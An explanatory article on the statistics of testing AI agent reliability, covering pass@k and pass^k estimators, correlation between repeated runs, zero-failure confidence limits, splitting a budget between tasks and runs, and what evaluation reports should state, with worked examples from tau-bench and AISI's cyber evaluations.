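Each trial needs a new sample of whatever the reliability claim is meant to cover, such as prompt wordings. Twenty trials that use two wordings ten times each provide little evidence about reliability on a third wording.

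Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* (2025) shows how much a narrow test can miss. Agents did 20 tasks such as booking flights and handling support tickets, some with simulated tool faults. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, they succeeded in 96.9% of runs on the original instructions. When Gupta added paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through, the success rate fell to 88.1%. The failure rate almost quadrupled, and repeating the original instructions any number of times would not have revealed this.

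### Eight successes in eight conversations

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, a test of customer service agents (same results in the conference paper, Yao and colleagues, 2025). In the retail part, an agent handles returns, exchanges and similar requests for an online shop, and GPT-4 plays the customer. Each of the 115 tasks has one correct outcome. At the end, a program checks whether the shop's database matches that outcome and whether the agent gave the customer the required information.

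GPT-4o, the best model at the time, succeeded in 61.2% of retail conversations. Its pass^8 was about 25%, but would have been 0.612⁸, or 2.0%, if every task had been equally hard.

GPT-4o has about a 25% chance of handling one randomly chosen problem correctly on all eight attempts. If eight customers bring eight separately chosen problems, its chance of handling all of them correctly is 2.0%. A shop that serves different customers all day is closer to the second case.

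The 25% also reflects more than the agent's random draws. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the simulated customer's to 1. The customer's instructions and the database stayed the same, but the customer's words varied, so the agent read different text in each conversation. Most of the variation probably started with the customer. Pass^8 therefore measures how well the agent handles different conversations about one problem, which is what a shop wants to know, but it doesn't isolate the effect of sampling.

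A simulated customer can also cause failures by making mistakes. The researchers read samples of failed conversations from the airline part of the test and attributed at most 4% of them to the customer.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Suppose a model succeeds in c of n runs on a task. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Yao and colleagues estimate the two measures with

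pass^k = mean over tasks of C(c, k)/C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − mean over tasks of C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Any group of k runs drawn from the n runs is a fair sample of how k runs might turn out. The first formula, for pass^k, gives the share of these groups that contain only successes. The second, for pass@k, subtracts from 1 the share that contain only failures. With six successes in ten runs, 20 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only successes, so the task's estimated pass^3 is 16.7%. Four groups contain only failures, so its estimated pass@3 is 96.7%.

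Raising the observed success rate to the power k is simpler, but it overestimates pass^k on average. Suppose a model succeeds at a task half the time, and a tester runs it twice to estimate pass^2. The observed rate is 0, 0.5 or 1, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Its square averages 37.5%, but the true value is 25%. The formula with C(c, k) gives 1 if both runs succeed and 0 otherwise, which averages 25%.

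These estimators need at least k runs per task. Three runs per task can't give a direct estimate of pass^8, so any pass^8 figure based on three runs relies on an assumption about how success rates vary between tasks.

The similar names also cause mistakes. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) quotes GPT-4o's τ-bench result as "25% pass@8". That can't be right, because pass@8 is the chance of at least one success in eight runs, which can't be lower than the chance of success in a single run.

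### What the drop from 61% to 25% says about ρ

A beta distribution with parameters a and b can link the two τ-bench figures. As Zhou and colleagues note, it gives pass^k as a product:

pass^k = a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

Each factor is the chance that the next run succeeds, given that all earlier runs succeeded. This chance rises with each success, because a success is evidence that the task is easy.

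The fit sets a/(a + b) to 0.612 and adjusts a + b until the product of eight factors is 25%, which gives a ≈ 0.845 and b ≈ 0.536. With these values, the first run succeeds 61% of the time, a second succeeds 77% of the time after one success, and an eighth succeeds 94% of the time after seven. The correlation between two conversations about the same problem, ρ = 1/(a + b + 1), is about 0.42. The customer's words may differ between those conversations.

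According to this fit, GPT-4o succeeds more than 90% of the time on about 26% of tasks and less than 10% of the time on about 8% of tasks. Its pass@8 would be about 91%.

The fit depends heavily on the choice of a beta distribution. These three hypothetical models all match the two published figures:

| How success rates vary between tasks | ρ | Predicted pass^32 |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on 25% of tasks, succeeds 48% of the time on the rest | 0.21 | 25% |
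| Beta distribution | 0.42 | 12% |
| Always fails on 30% of tasks, succeeds 88% of the time on the rest | 0.69 | 1% |

The first and last rows give the extreme values of ρ possible for a distribution with a mean of 61.2% and a pass^8 of 25%. The true ρ is probably nearer the middle, because Yao and colleagues found a wide spread of success rates when they ran GPT-4 Turbo at least 40 times on each retail task. They also used those runs to find and repair ambiguous tasks, which would have removed some tasks that every run failed.

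Zhou and colleagues tested the beta method by fitting it to half of their programming problems and predicting what share of the other half a model would pass five times out of five. Averaged over many random splits, the predictions were off by 1.6 percentage points per model. For a single split, they were off by 7.9 points on average, no better than assuming that the share was the same in both halves. The method is useful for drawing a whole curve from a few figures, but it can't make up for having too few tasks.

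### More recent results

Few published pass^k figures cover current frontier models. The best agent in FinancialAuditBench scored 69% for one attempt and 44% for succeeding in all eight attempts, which gives a ρ of about 0.57 by the same beta calculation. This is higher than GPT-4o's 0.42, but the tasks were different, and FinancialAuditBench had no simulated customer to vary the conversation.

Gupta's results are too few to estimate ρ well. On travel tasks, one agent design succeeded in 87.5% of runs, and both runs in a pair succeeded 75% of the time. That is slightly below the 76.6% expected for independent runs, although copies that share a task can't be negatively correlated. With only five tasks in each area, chance easily explains the gap. The figures also imply that the two runs in a pair never both failed, which can happen in a small sample even if ρ is fairly high.

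When pass^k is averaged over tasks, variation in difficulty is enough to make it differ from the average success rate raised to the power k, so the difference alone doesn't show that runs are coupled. Gupta suggests that "stochastic coupling" between runs often causes the difference, and Khanal and colleagues likewise treat it as a violation of the assumption that runs are independent and identically distributed.

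Khanal and colleagues' main experiment is another reason to be careful about which tasks a claim covers. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. Average partial credit fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing. A good record on short software tasks is therefore weak evidence of how models will do on long ones.

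### A thousand runs without a failure

Ignoring the differences between tasks made GPT-4o's chance of eight successes look too low. It also makes the evidence look too strong when a test produces no failures.

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs without failing. If the tester drew a new task at random for each run, every run had the same chance q of failing, even if some tasks are much harder than others. The chance of no failures is (1 − q)^1000, which drops below 5% when q exceeds 0.3%. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n after n independent successes and no failures.

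Now suppose the tester drew only ten tasks and ran each one 100 times. Let f be the share of tasks in the wider work that the agent always fails. If the agent never fails the other tasks, the tester sees no failures with probability (1 − f)¹⁰. This drops below 5% only when f exceeds 25.9%. A record of no failures is therefore compatible with an agent that always fails the same quarter of tasks.

| Test with no failures | 95% limit on the average failure rate for the tested tasks | 95% limit on q for similar tasks |
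|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks, one run each | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 100 tasks, 10 runs each | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| 10 tasks, 100 runs each | 0.3% | 25.9% |
| One task, 1,000 runs | 0.3% | 95% |

The last column depends only on the number of tasks, because the limit must allow for tasks that always fail, and repeating other tasks can't reveal them. Someone who knew ρ could set a tighter limit, but no one can estimate ρ from data without failures. Borrowing a value from another test doesn't help much either. With a ρ of 0.74, the median in Zhou and colleagues' study, 1,000 runs on ten tasks would give about as much information as 13 runs on separate tasks.

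Showing that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks takes about 3,000 separate tasks without a failure. Even then, the claim holds only for work like the tasks in the test. If the tester chose those tasks because they were easy to write or grade, the real work may be harder.

### Three completions in ten attempts

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model took over a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. No model had completed it before.

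For three successes in ten trials, a standard exact method gives a 95% interval of 6.7% to 65.2% for the success probability. Three or more successes would happen 2.5% of the time if the true probability were at the lower end, and three or fewer would happen 2.5% of the time if it were at the upper end.

This interval is for one network, one version of the model and a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. It doesn't estimate success on other networks, because all ten attempts were on the same one. The model failed to complete AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower". AISI also cautions that its networks have no active defenders and that the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended system.

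Even so, repeating one task made sense here, because a single success shows that the model can carry out the whole attack, and a real attacker could try more than once. Three successes in ten give an estimate of 92% for pass@5 on this network. That estimate is very rough, since the interval for one attempt gives a range of 29% to 99.5% for five.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally good versions with nine successes between them in ten attempts each would differ by at least three about 37% of the time. Completing Cooling Tower is further evidence of improvement, since the earlier version had never completed it.

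AISI uses a larger set of shorter tasks to estimate how capabilities are growing, and leaves out the two networks because there are only two. It calculates uncertainty intervals by repeatedly resampling both the tasks and the runs, so they account for the choice of tasks as well as variation between runs. But the set contains only six tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, but by the zero-failure calculation, it could still fail every attempt at up to 39% of similar long tasks. Running the same six tasks more times would not lower that figure. AISI notes that these models are at the limit of what the tasks can measure.

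### Dividing a budget between tasks and runs

A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between more tasks and more runs on each task. Let n be the number of tasks and m the number of runs per task. Write V for the input variance and S for the sampling variance. As an estimate of q, the observed failure rate has variance

(V + S/m)/n

More runs per task reduce only the sampling part, while more tasks reduce both parts.

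When the only limit is the total number of runs, B = nm, the variance is V/n + S/B, which is smallest with as many tasks as possible and one run each. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs in which V is five times S. Using 100 tasks with four runs each makes the standard error 68% lower than using ten tasks with 40 runs each. Using 400 tasks with one run each would cut that lower standard error by almost half.

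In the same paper, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a standard error that treats all nm runs as independent, which conflicts with this result. For GPT-5 on GAIA level 1, where ρ is 0.77 and each question is run 64 times, that formula would make the confidence interval about seven times too narrow for generalizing to new questions.

New tasks usually do cost something, because someone has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues let c_p be the cost of a new task and c_g the cost of a run, so the total cost is n(c_p + m × c_g). For a given budget, the variance is then proportional to

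(V + S/m) × (c_p + m × c_g)

When multiplied out, only two terms depend on m. One is V × c_g × m, which grows with m, and the other is S × c_p/m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of runs per task is

m* = √((S × c_p)/(V × c_g)) = √((1 − ρ)/ρ) × √(c_p/c_g)

In τ-bench, a retail conversation cost about $0.61, including the simulated customer. If writing and checking a new task had cost $61, the best design would have used about 12 runs per task with a ρ of 0.42, and about six with a ρ of 0.74.

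The tester doesn't need to get m, the number of runs per problem, exactly right. In Zhou and colleagues' study, five runs per problem would be the best choice if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as a run. If a new problem actually cost ten times that much, five runs would give a confidence interval only 1.3% wider than the best design would. If it cost a tenth as much, the interval would be 9% wider. Even when the formula gives a value near 1, it is still worth running some problems at least twice to estimate ρ.

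### When to run one task many times

The formula for m* assumes that the tester wants to know about new tasks. If only the tasks in the test matter, V drops out and the variance is S/(nm), so enough runs on the same tasks can bring it as close to zero as the tester wants.

In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 59.6% of its 495 runs over 99 problems. As an estimate for those same problems, this score has a 95% interval 4.1 percentage points wide. As an estimate for new problems of the same kind, its interval is 18.2 points wide. Treating all 495 runs as independent gives an interval of 8.6 points, which is too wide for the same problems and too narrow for new ones.

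A company that sends one fixed prompt every night, for example, needs to know p(x) for that prompt. If 299 runs produce no failures, the company can be 95% confident that p(x) is below 1%. Testing hundreds of prompts it will never use would be a poor substitute. But if the prompt includes each day's sales figures, the input changes every night, so the test should include many days' figures.

Running one task many times is also useful for finding out whether a particular dangerous action is possible at all, as in AISI's test. It is necessary for estimating pass^k directly when k is large, and Wang's results showed that it makes comparisons between two models more sensitive.

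### How many failures arrive at once

An operator of many copies may care more about how many fail on the same day than about any one task. The expected number of failures is the number of runs times q, whatever ρ is, so a thousand runs a day with a 2% failure rate produce an average of 20 failures. Correlation changes how much the daily number varies around that average.

If N runs are in groups of g that share an input, and the groups' inputs are unrelated, then

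variance of the number of failures = N × q(1 − q) × (1 + (g − 1)ρ)

Suppose a model always fails on 1% of inputs and fails 1.01% of the time on the rest. Its average failure rate, q, is then 2%, and the correlation between two copies' failures on the same input, ρ, is 0.49.

| How 1,000 runs share inputs | Expected failures | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 50 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
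| A separate input for each run | 20 | 4.4 | Less than one in a million |
| 100 inputs, ten runs on each | 20 | 10.3 | About 0.9% |
| One input for all runs | 20 | 99 | 1% |

In the last case, about ten runs fail on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 fail on the other day. An operator who watches the fleet for 30 days has a 74% chance of never seeing a day when all 1,000 fail. The operator would then estimate a failure rate of about 1%, half the true rate, and might employ only enough people to fix ten failures a day.

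Runs on different inputs can also fail together when many similar requests arrive around the same time. Operators can measure this from their own records without working out which inputs are related. If the number of runs per day, N, is about constant and q is the overall failure rate, they can divide the variance of the daily failure counts by N × q(1 − q). The result should be close to 1 + (N − 1)r, where r is the average correlation between the failures of two runs on the same day.

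Suppose a fleet does 1,000 runs a day and averages 20 failures, with a standard deviation of 15. The variance is 225, compared with 19.6 for independent failures, so the ratio is 11.5 and r is about 0.01. Such a small correlation would be hard to detect by comparing pairs of runs, but it more than triples the standard deviation.

An operator should calculate both the expected number of failures per day and the chance that failures exceed what the staff can handle in a day. Past records help estimate that chance only if they include some bad days, so the operator also needs to consider what all the copies share, such as a model version or a search service, and how many copies would fail if it broke.

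### What a report should state

The number of successes and runs for each task is the most useful thing a report can include, because readers can calculate q, ρ, pass@k and pass^k from it. A pooled total, such as 1,000 successes in 1,000 runs, doesn't show whether the test used ten tasks or 1,000.

The report should also list what changed between runs and what stayed fixed, including the wording, random seeds, stored answers, model version, temperature, and any shared files or tools. For agents, it should specify whether each run started with a clean copy of the files and whether it used live services. It should describe how the testers chose the tasks, graded the results, and counted runs that timed out or returned nothing.

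Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the input variance, the sampling variance and ρ next to the score, and calculating intervals by resampling whole problems instead of single runs. The report should say whether an interval is for the problems in the test or for new ones. Resampling doesn't work when there are no failures, because every resample will also have none. The report should then use the zero-failure limit.

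Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend reporting ρ, and they argue that an improvement in accuracy is trustworthy only if ρ rises too. This rule can reject a real improvement. Suppose one model always fails on half of the tasks and never fails on the rest, while another succeeds 90% of the time on every task. Switching from the first model to the second raises accuracy from 50% to 90% but lowers ρ from 1 to 0. Readers need ρ to judge how uncertain a score is and how likely a failure is to repeat, but a higher value isn't better in itself.

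An accurate report of the test with ten tasks and 100 runs each would name the tasks, state that the agent never failed any of them, and give a 95% upper limit of 0.3% on its average failure rate for those tasks. It would add that, if the testers drew the tasks at random from a wider body of work, the agent could still fail up to 26% of that work.
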